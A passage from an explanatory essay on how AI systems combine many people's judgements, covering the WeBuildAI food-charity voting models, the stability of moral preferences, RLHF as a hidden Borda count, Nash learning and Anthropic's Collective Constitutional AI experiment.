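A food charity can let each person's model vote on a decision because it can wait a few seconds, whereas a self-driving car has no time to consult many models and needs a single averaged one. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping people involved with the charity build models of their own judgements, which vote on where each donation should go.

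Staff dispatchers had been making these choices by hand, sometimes more than 100 a day each, and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to share the food more fairly, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so reaching poorer ones could mean longer drives for volunteers.

### Building a model and checking it

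The 23 participants came from four groups: staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. The full process had four steps:

1. The participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two made-up organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, number of clients, local poverty, weeks since the last donation and a few other factors. A program fitted a linear model to the answers, as in the Moral Machine system.
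2. The participant wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor.
3. Anyone whose views had changed by then could answer another 50 to 100 questions to retrain the fitted model.
4. The participant answered 50 new questions, compared the two models without knowing which was which, and chose one to vote for them.

For the 14 people with complete figures, the fitted models matched 83% of the new answers on average, and the handwritten rules matched 78%. But for two of the volunteers, the fitted models matched only 56% and 68%, while the volunteers' own rules matched 80% and 88%.

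Ten of the 15 people who reached the last step chose the fitted model. A shelter director did not, although it matched 90% of his answers and his own rule matched 76%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. A staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote her rule but travel time when she compared pairs, and she chose the fitted model because she found it more practical. Her views conflicted like those of Baum's environmentalist who drives fast, but she decided for herself which set of views should count.

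The other eight participants left before the last step. The final system still used all 23 models, so about a third of them voted on behalf of people who had never approved them.

### Dividing up the votes

All but one of the participants who gave a view thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged their proposals:

| Group | Participants | Share of votes | Votes per person, out of 100 |
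|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

Even the donors thought that donors should have the least say. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients know little about how the deliveries work, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff at the recipient organisations could speak for them. These are understandable reasons for a first trial, but the vote still excluded the group with the most at stake.

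For each donation, every model ranks all eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher then sees the top twelve, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is simple and robust to errors in the models. Participants liked that it gives every organisation a score, though three said they found it hard to think of an alternative.

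Lee and colleagues also doubt that anyone could gain by misreporting their views, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. This argument is less convincing for recipient organisations, because a large food pantry stays large and its representative could benefit repeatedly from a model that favours size.

### What changed

To test the system, the researchers replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

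| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median local poverty rate | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing organisations at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so greater equality alone is not evidence for voting. More impressively, the models sent food to poorer areas without lengthening the trips. However, the test didn't include any other voting rule, or one staff member's model used on its own. The participants already agreed that higher poverty and shorter distances should count in an organisation's favour, so much simpler methods might have done as well.

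In interviews, all the participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. However, one volunteer came to trust the charity less because its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. The study had no comparison group, and the interviewers were from the team that built the system. One donor considered the algorithm fair partly because he had come to trust the researchers, a reason that wouldn't apply to people who had never met them.

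The team built the tool into the charity's existing software and described field deployment as the next step. The published effects therefore come from a simulation and interviews, not from dispatchers using the tool in their daily work.

### Why the Borda count tolerates errors

Some of the same researchers studied which voting rules still work when the models get people's rankings slightly wrong. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), they assume that a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair of options it puts in the wrong order:

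P(predicted ranking) ∝ φ^(number of pairs in the wrong order)

φ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means better predictions. A model often swaps two options that a person ranks next to each other, but rarely swaps two that the person ranks far apart.

Kahng and colleagues prove that if two options have sufficiently different average Borda scores, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that this guarantee fails for every rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever these form a consistent order. For any level of error, some electorates have clear majorities that the errors will probably reverse, however many people vote.

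Suppose 520 people rank three organisations in the order A, B, C and 480 rank them B, C, A. When φ is 1/9, the models correctly order two options that are adjacent in a person's ranking 90% of the time, and the person's first and last choices 98% of the time.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | **520** to 480 | 478 to **522** |
| A against C | **520** to 480 | **557** to 443 |
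| B against C | **1,000** to 0 | **900** to 100 |
| Order by majorities | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Borda points for A, B and C | 1,040, 1,480, 480 | 1,035, 1,422, 543 |
| Order by Borda count | B, A, C | B, A, C |

The 520 people who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, so the models swap them for about 52 people. The other 480 rank B first and A last, and the models swap them for only about 10. The errors don't cancel out, so A loses its majority. Under the Borda count, swapping two neighbours moves one point from one to the other, which hardly affects B's lead of 440 points.

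However, the Borda count is robust only in the sense that it consistently gives the same result. Here it reliably puts B first, although 520 of the 1,000 people prefer A to B. Someone who thinks the majority should decide has no reason to replace a rule that sometimes gets the majority's preference wrong with one that goes against it every time. In this example, the errors reverse the order of A and B only if fewer than about 54.5% of people prefer A.

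The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for the charity than for a large electorate. Three of the charity's 23 voters hold 46% of the votes, so errors average out only about as well as they would among 12 equal voters. And the proof assumes that each model's errors are random and independent of the others', which is false if a linear model misrepresents many people in the same way.

### What a linear model misses

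Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They used the answers to break ties in a kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Using public judgements only to break ties limits the damage that a poor model of them can do. But the method assumes that people have stable preferences that a weighted sum of each patient's features can represent.

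To test these assumptions, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Participants said which features of a patient should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their choices. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum can't express. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the danger to the patient became serious. Others counted a patient's children only if the children were young.

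One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Suppose that for her, having any dependents is worth five extra years of life. A linear model has to give each dependent the same value, so it might settle on 2.5 years. It would then make mistakes in both directions:

| Choice | Her scores | The model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years and one dependent, or 14 years and none | **15**, 14 | 12.5, **14** |
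| 10 years and two dependents, or 12 years and one | 15, **17** | **15**, 14.5 |

If many people share her view, the models will make the same mistakes for all of them, and the combined ranking will favour patients with large families more than any of these people wanted. Handwritten rules can avoid this, and the food charity's participants often included steps in theirs. That may be why the handwritten rules worked so much better for the two volunteers.

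The interviews don't show how many votes a linear model would get wrong, because Keswani and colleagues didn't fit any models, and people's explanations may not match how they decide. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees on the food data, but linear models predicted best.

### The same dilemma on another day

A model that perfectly matches someone's answers one day may be wrong a few days later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 30 participants in one study and 82 in another. Each session had 60 choices, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order.

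In the larger study, three of the repeated choices were easy, and people gave their most common answer at least 99% of the time. The other three were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain 20 years and had one, but had waited two years longer and could work more hours after the transplant. About 63% of answers favoured the first patient. On the controversial choices, people gave their most common answer only 86% to 88% of the time, so two answers from the same person would differ roughly one time in five. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since the researchers excluded sessions in which people failed an attention check, and participants almost never changed a choice when asked to confirm it. People's answers were less stable on choices they found difficult.

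Boerstler and colleagues didn't measure whether the group's verdict changed too. In a large group, the verdict usually wouldn't change. If 60% of people lean towards one patient and everyone goes against their leaning 14% of the time, that patient still gets about 57% of the votes. But with 23 voters of equal weight, 14 of whom lean towards the patient, the patient would lose the election about one time in seven.

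### What such a vote is worth

A wrongly predicted ballot attributes to someone a view she would reject. Letting her inspect her model, as the charity's participants could, is a direct remedy. An unstable ballot is a different problem, because she may have no settled view to predict. Counting it does little harm if she wavers because she finds the two patients almost equally deserving, since she then has little reason to object to either result. It matters more if her answer depends on her mood, because the vote then counts a passing mood as a considered judgement.

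Asking the same question again helps to detect inconsistent answers and to correct for them. Someone who goes against her usual answer 14% of the time, at random, would do so only about 5% of the time if the system took the majority of three answers. If a person is evenly split, repetition won't settle her answer, but it will reveal the split, and the system could then record a tie. Repetition can also help to distinguish wavering from a change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats kidney scenarios within and between sessions. A person who contradicts herself within an hour is probably wavering, while one who switches in the second week and sticks to the new answer may have learned something.

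Discussion might produce more considered answers. Four of Keswani and colleagues' 20 participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining their reasons. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then realised that they might indicate quality of life. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys, or using citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public deliberate. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether discussion made people's answers steadier, and an interviewer's questions can also push someone towards a view they soon drop. Asking participants to make the same choices again two weeks after a discussion would show whether their new views had lasted.

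Discussion also lets people question the choices themselves. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which looks at algorithms that assign pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences is too narrow a form of participation and may even hold back social justice. Someone asked to choose between two kidney patients has no way to say that the waiting list itself is unfair. Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild* recounts a broader process, in which the United States replaced its national kidney-allocation algorithm in December 2014 after more than a decade of open debate and planning. That may be a reasonable time to spend on a national policy about life and death, but few developers of AI systems would wait that long.

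## How training on human preferences acts as a voting rule

Chatbot developers combine many people's judgements without a vote or a discussion when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three steps:

1. For each prompt, a rater sees two answers and picks the better one.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, so that the scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible.
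3. Developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a rater prefers *a* to *b*) = e^r(*a*) / (e^r(*a*) + e^r(*b*))

Here r(*a*) is the score of answer *a*. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will pick each half the time. If one answer leads by 1 point, they will pick it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 2 points, 88%. The Moral Machine system used a similar formula, but fitted separate weights for each visitor before averaging them. RLHF fits one set of scores to everybody's choices at once, as if all the raters had the same preferences and differed only by mistake.

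This is reasonable when there is a correct answer that raters sometimes miss. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that it is much less reasonable when people disagree because they have different values. In that case the fitted score is the outcome of an election, and we can ask which voting rule produced it.

### A Borda count in disguise

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the rule is the Borda count. The result assumes plenty of comparisons, raters who compare all pairs equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. The model fits the comparisons best when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers that win most often get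 the highest scores. An answer's average win rate is its Borda count divided by the most points it could have got.

Suppose 55 people rank three answers *x*, *y*, *z* and 45 rank them *y*, *z*, *x*. The Borda count gives *y* 145 points (55 + 45 × 2), *x* 110 (55 × 2) and *z* 45. So *y* wins, although 55 of the 100 people prefer *x* to *y*. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to their choices gives scores of about 1.52 for *y*, 0.99 for *x* and 0 for *z*.

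| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| *y* or *x* | 45% | 63% |
| *x* or *z* | 55% | 73% |
| *y* or *z* | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first reverses the majority's preference. But the average win rates match exactly, with *y* winning 72.5% of its comparisons in both columns and *x* winning 55%.

*y* may be the right winner, though the way it gets its lead is a problem. Nobody ranks *y* last, whereas 45 people rank *x* last, so choosing *x* could be an extreme action if those people find it barely tolerable.

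### The answers that raters see

Everyone ranks *z* below *y*, so *z* has no chance of winning. But if the developers drop *z*, *x* beats *y* by 55 to 45, even though nobody has changed their mind. Arrow's theorem makes it hard for any rule based on rankings to avoid this.

Even when *z* stays in the set, the result can also depend on how often it appears. If the developers draw the answers for each comparison at random, *y* wins only when *z* makes up more than a tenth of the draws. The 45 people rank *x* below even *z*, which suggests that they dislike *x* more than the other 55 dislike *y*. One could defend the role of *z* on that basis, but the evidence is the same whether *z* appears in 5% of the draws or in 30%.

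In RLHF, a language model usually writes the answers and tends to produce many versions of the same few. Suppose it writes *x* in nine different wordings, and *y* and *z* in one each. If people are indifferent between the wordings, *x* now wins, because *z* is only one answer in eleven. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives an answer less weight the more similar answers it has. This reduces the effect of paraphrases, but somebody has to decide which answers count as similar, and a computer may classify two answers as similar even though one adds a moral caveat.

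When several raters judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's verdict and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this seemingly technical decision also changes the voting rule, from the Borda count to Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories. In the example, *x* wins both of its contests, so it wins the election when the data are cleaned this way.

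People who know how the score works may also answer strategically. If the 55 claim to prefer *z* to *y*, then *y* falls to 90 points, *z* rises to 100, and *x* wins with 110. As with the Moral Machine, this is mainly a danger when a large group does it.

### From scores to behaviour

The third step determines how much a lead in the scores matters. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each answer as follows:

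new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β · score)

A higher β means a weaker penalty for differing from the original model. If the three answers start out equally likely, then with β at 1 the chatbot gives *y* 55% of the time, *x* 33% and *z* 12%. With β at 5, it gives *y* 93% of the time and almost never gives *z*. Developers who raise β to make a chatbot more helpful therefore also turn a divided vote into a policy that almost always gives the same answer. Halpern and colleagues discuss research on this effect under the name "preference collapse".

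Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, examine how this affects the influence of individual raters. They consider a system that chooses between two answers with exactly the probabilities its scores imply. They assume that raters always pick the answer they prefer, and that each rater's share of the labels is the same for every kind of comparison. Under these and some other simplifying assumptions, RLHF is on average as good for each rater as following the wishes of one rater drawn by lottery, where each rater's chance of being drawn equals her share of the labels.

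The table of fitted scores shows why. Whether we follow a randomly chosen person or the fitted scores, *y* wins 72.5% of its comparisons, even though the two methods differ on every pair.

This result is more generous to minorities than one might expect, but it has two drawbacks. First, someone who labels ten times as many comparisons as another rater has ten times the influence, which is hard to justify if the labels are meant to represent the public. Developers could correct for this by giving less weight to each label from a prolific rater. Second, influence is proportional only if the system chooses with the probabilities that the scores imply. If a developer instead trains it to maximise the score, it chooses the Borda winner nearly every time.

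Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. This limit would protect people from extreme actions much more directly than ordinary RLHF does. But to apply it, a developer needs to know what each person or group prefers, and pooled, anonymous labels don't preserve that information.

### How much is at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot on its users' preferences will make it mention the grant less often. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, and the other 20 each gain 50. Mentioning the grant brings a net gain of 920 points, but users would vote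 against it by 80 to 20.

The same feature that protects the Borda count from fanatics makes it underrate the interests of those 20. It still ranks answers by their average benefit if people's disagreements are spread in the same way over every answer, but it can misrank them when a few people have far more at stake than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

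Social choice theorists measure how bad the result can get by its distortion. For each set of preferences that would have produced the same comparisons, they divide the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve by the average benefit of the chosen policy. The distortion is the largest of these ratios, so a distortion of 10 means that people may be getting only a tenth of the average benefit that was possible.

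Halpern and colleagues set out bounds that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025. They hold when each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number η. If η is high, people nearly always pick the answer that benefits them more, even when the difference is small.

| Method | Worst-case distortion when η is large |
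|---|---|
| RLHF without the penalty for straying | At least about η, and at most some multiple of η² |
| Nash learning | At most about η/2 |
| Any method that uses one comparison from each person | At least about η/2 |

When η is 20, the leading terms give at least 20 for RLHF and 10 for the best possible method. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because how much they hesitate reflects how much they care. Suppose answer A is worth 0.05 to 60 people and nothing to the other 40, while answer B is worth 1 to those 40 and nothing to the 60. B is better on average, by 0.40 to 0.03. If η is 1, the 60 choose almost at random while the 40 mostly choose B, so A gets only 42% of the votes. If η is 100, nearly everyone picks the answer that is better for them, and A wins with 60%.

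Distortion measures losses by the utilitarian sum, and other standards need even more information. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish a public that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split evenly between strong opposing preferences. The Nash product treats those cases very differently. So developers who collect only one comparison from each person can't apply the Nash product, which Moore and colleagues' participants mostly followed when they chose a compromise. Two comparisons from each person are enough under certain conditions, because they show which preferences go together. Collecting the second seems like little extra work for a rule that people find fairer.

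### Two standards in one score

Raters can also disagree because developers asked them different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with an Anthropic data set in which half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. Then they gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied.

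| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With a single score, a very helpful but quite harmful answer can outscore a safe refusal. The last row uses the proposed alternative, which estimates a spread of scores for each answer. A wide spread suggests that the answer does well by one standard and badly by another. Judging answers by the bottom 1% of the spread roughly halved the failures and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The improvement came from using the low end of the spread, since the same model failed more often than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, when answers were judged by their average score.

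This is a sensible way to treat a standard such as avoiding harm, which should sometimes override the others. It is riskier when the two standards are the views of two groups of people because, like maximin, it lets whichever group judges an answer more harshly decide the outcome.

### When unanimous raters lose

The Borda count at least satisfies Pareto efficiency, so it never overrules unanimous raters. Ge and colleagues show that RLHF can violate even this condition once the reward model has to generalise. A real reward model can't store a separate score for every answer, because it must also score answers that nobody has compared. In their analysis, the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, as in the Moral Machine system.

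Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one rater to explain the problem. In this version with made-up numbers, the rater values a unit of detail at 0.5 and a unit of tact at 1. The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, which limits how large the weights can be.

| Answer | Detail | Tact | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
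|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers *c* to *b*, but the fitted scores rank *b* above *c*. Two of her three comparisons involve *a*, which differs from the others mainly in having much more detail. Putting nearly all the weight on detail makes those two choices look most probable, but it reverses the small difference between *b* and *c*. Disagreements among several raters have the same effect as the limit on the weights, because large weights make the choices of those who disagree look very improbable.

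Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with the Bradley-Terry formula and a wide range of similar methods. The same methods also fail a second condition, pairwise majority consistency. If the majority's verdicts on all the pairs form a consistent ranking that the reward model can express, this condition requires the model to adopt that ranking.

They propose a rule that meets both conditions, with the cumbersome name "leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality". As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, the rule fills the ranking from the top:

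1. Score each answer by how many head-to-head majorities it wins.
2. For the next place, take the highest-scoring answer that is still unplaced.
3. Check that some set of weights could produce the ranking so far, and that no answer ranks above one that everybody prefers to it. If either check fails, try the next answer.
4. Repeat until every answer has a place.

The unanimity condition is easier to defend than pairwise majority consistency, because it is hard to think of a moral reason for overruling a unanimous public. In the example with 55 and 45 people, pairwise majority consistency requires *x* to win, although *y* is arguably the better compromise. Someone who wants to avoid extreme actions might well prefer a rule that violates this condition.

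Unanimity is also rare among large groups of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore suggest applying the result to systems whose "voters" are a few principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. In such a system, an answer that is worse on every principle could still get the higher score.

They also show that a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a fix. The failure can still occur if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with limits on its size and weights. Better data does help, at least in an idealised setting. If the differences between the compared answers are all equally large and point equally often in every direction, a weighted sum respects unanimity again, though it may still go against consistent majorities. Developers can choose which answers to compare, so this is probably easier to put into practice than a new voting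 rule.

Ge and colleagues' rule works only if a weighted sum can express a suitable ranking, and often no weighted sum can. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank the answers in ascending or descending order, but never put the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues measure how much one has to adjust the scores of individual answers by hand to meet the conditions. In this example, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's score is enough to put it first.

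Such adjustments don't carry over to answers that the model hasn't seen. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second method that also improves the weights themselves. On a data set of real preferences, the resulting reward model violated the conditions 16.12% less often than one fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. That is an improvement, but about five-sixths of the violations remained. (They also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which they say one can correct without changing the result.)

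### Keeping the disagreement

Other methods avoid squeezing everyone's preferences into one score. Nash learning from human feedback takes its name from the same mathematician as the Nash product but is a different idea. It treats training as a game between two chatbots, each of which tries to give the answer that more people prefer. The developer looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

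the π that maximises the smallest value, over all π′, of P(people prefer π's answer to π′'s)

In practice, the chatbot trains against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, so if a chatbot always gave the same answer, most people would prefer one of the other two. The maximal lottery gives A a third of the time, B four-ninths and C two-ninths, and no other policy beats it on average.

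Maximal lotteries often give minorities no share, despite the name. If one answer beats all the others head to head, the maximal lottery selects it every time. When 55 people prefer *x* and 45 prefer *y*, it always gives *x*, whereas proportional chances voting would give *y* 45% of the time. Nash learning has the best possible distortion, but distortion concerns the total benefit in the worst case, not how that benefit is shared. So the method solves the problem of cycles but does little about the problem of extreme actions.

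Another approach is to train several reward models. Some researchers sort raters into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their choices, and fit one model to each group. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't use groups and instead searches for a small set of models whose rankings differ as often as people's do. If 55% of people prefer *x* to *y*, models with 55% of the weight should rank *x* above *y*. In the example, two models would be enough, one for each ranking.

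This preserves more information than any single score, but the chatbot still has to respond. It could show several answers, pick one model at random for each request, or use whichever model best matches the user. Each of these is itself an aggregation rule. Matching the user works well for questions of taste but is less suitable for moral questions, because the people affected by an answer may not be the ones who asked for it. Halpern and colleagues also mention the worry that it will reinforce users' existing views.

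### Where models match people's moral judgements

If training favours one answer over a range of answers, chatbots should match people's moral judgements best where people agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern. The researchers took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, for example by refusing to pay for a brother's degree. The dilemmas came with 51,776 judgements, about 32 each. The researchers rewrote the dilemmas so that models wouldn't recognise them, and put each one to ten models as many times as people had judged it.

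The share of "acceptable" verdicts from people and from models differed by an average of 25 percentage points for OpenAI's models and 28 for Anthropic's. Pooling the verdicts of several models reduced the gap to 22 points. The models came close to people when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pooled verdicts.

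Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be off by 5 points where 95% of people agree and by 50 points where they are evenly split. So the gap is wide on divisive dilemmas because the models kept giving much the same verdict where people gave different ones, not because they misunderstood the dilemmas. The models' reasons were also narrower. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs.

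We would expect this if training had concentrated on the highest-scoring answers, but the experiment doesn't show that preference training caused it. The people were also volunteers from one forum, and the models are now old. Russo and colleagues reduced the gap without retraining by prompting the models with values drawn from those that people mention on similar topics. They report that this improved alignment by 64.3%.

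It isn't clear that a chatbot should copy the distribution of people's verdicts. Someone who asks whether she was wrong gains nothing from a verdict drawn at random to match public opinion. It would be more useful to tell her that people disagree and why.

### Preferences and moral judgements

One can also object that the choices RLHF combines aren't moral judgements in the first place. A rater may prefer an answer for its tone or length. Even when she cares about the content, she is usually following instructions to choose the more helpful or less biased answer, rather than to say what is right. Conitzer and colleagues list how raters' stated judgements relate to their real preferences as one of the questions RLHF leaves open. Raters are often paid online workers, and Bachmann and colleagues note that the people affected by a system are typically not the ones who label its data.

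In the Pell Grant example, the well-off users said which answers they found useful for themselves. If the company had asked them whether a chatbot for all students should mention aid for poor ones, many would probably have said yes. In that case, a better question would have helped more than a better voting rule.

The objection is sound, but the choice of rule still matters. Fitting one score to a divided group produces a Borda count whether the group is comparing recipes or moral views. Developers who switched to asking moral questions would still have to deal with *x*, *y* and *z*.

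Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the rule for combining preferences openly, with the help of social choice theory. They expect three benefits: a fairer system, because it takes account of more people; more accurate feedback on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something; and wider acceptance. Wider acceptance is uncertain, because people who learn how a rule works may also learn that it works against them. But developers who use RLHF are already applying some rule, and an engineer who removes a weak answer from the comparisons or merges several raters' votes has no reason to think that this could change which answer wins. If developers chose the rule openly, other people could notice such effects and object.

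Choosing a voting rule openly also involves choosing what to ask people. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that people find natural to give, that reveals what they value, and that developers can use in training. Comparisons are easy to give and to use but reveal rather little. Written principles may reveal more, but developers then have to decide who writes them and how to combine them.

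## Chatbot rules written and voted on by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it produced the first language model trained on principles that members of the public had chosen together.

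The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a chatbot on a list of written principles called a constitution. A model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." These choices then serve as training data. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out, people can read and debate such a list much more easily than they can infer the values behind raters' choices in RLHF.

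### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month, because people in unscreened pilots often submitted nonsense. Huang and colleagues expected little bias from this, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it. But the screening required more than that, so the sample probably overrepresented people interested in AI.

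The process had six steps:

1. The organisers put 21 example statements on Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements.
2. Participants voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own.
3. CIP removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275 of the 1,127.
4. Polis sorted the participants into groups that voted alike.
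5. The researchers scored each statement by how widely the groups agreed with it, and kept the highest-scoring ones.
6. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which gave 75 principles.

Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues print 34, which matches the number of votes per submitted statement.)

The third step already involved moral choices. CIP removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no way to do this. Many AI systems can now send messages, so the statement would raise a real moral question.

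### The consensus score

The score in the fifth step is called group-aware consensus:

GAC(*s*) = Π_g P(agree | *g*, *s*)

P(agree | *g*, *s*) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*, and the score multiplies these chances together. Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid participants. Two made-up statements show how the score works:

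| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants who agree | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 90% | 20% | **65%** | 0.18 |
| Statement Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | **0.36** |

X has more supporters, but Y scores twice as high. Neither would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% agreement in both groups. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. This is only partly right, because a statement needs at least 72% support in each group, even if everyone in the other group agrees.

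The score resembles the Nash product, except that it gives both groups equal weight whatever their size and measures how many people agree, not how much they care. It protects only minorities that Polis detects. If 5% of each group find a principle intolerable and everyone else agrees with it, the principle scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily.

Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because their training method was known to work with a document of that length. As a result, the length of Anthropic's document determined how much agreement a public statement needed to be included. The median statement scored 0.70, so quite a few were probably close to the cut-off. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements got about 139 votes, roughly 49 of them from the smaller group.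 The sampling error for a statement near the cut-off would then be about 0.05 in either direction, so a different thousand Americans could have produced a noticeably different list.

### What the filter leaves out

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often describes what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

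The publicly written rules offer little guidance on divisive questions. Participants saw one statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both failed because the groups did not agree on them. The researchers had marked eight of their 21 example statements as potentially controversial, and only the one against conspiracy theories clearly has a counterpart among the 75 principles. The others included protecting free speech even when it is offensive, prioritising marginalised communities, and supporting democracy. The principles that passed include choosing the response that is "most acceptable" and the one that "has the most good qualities".

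Huang and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign of common ground across partisan divides. Some of that common ground may be real, but vague statements are easy to agree with. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be "fair and impartial", including people who would disagree about whether a given answer on abortion was fair. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

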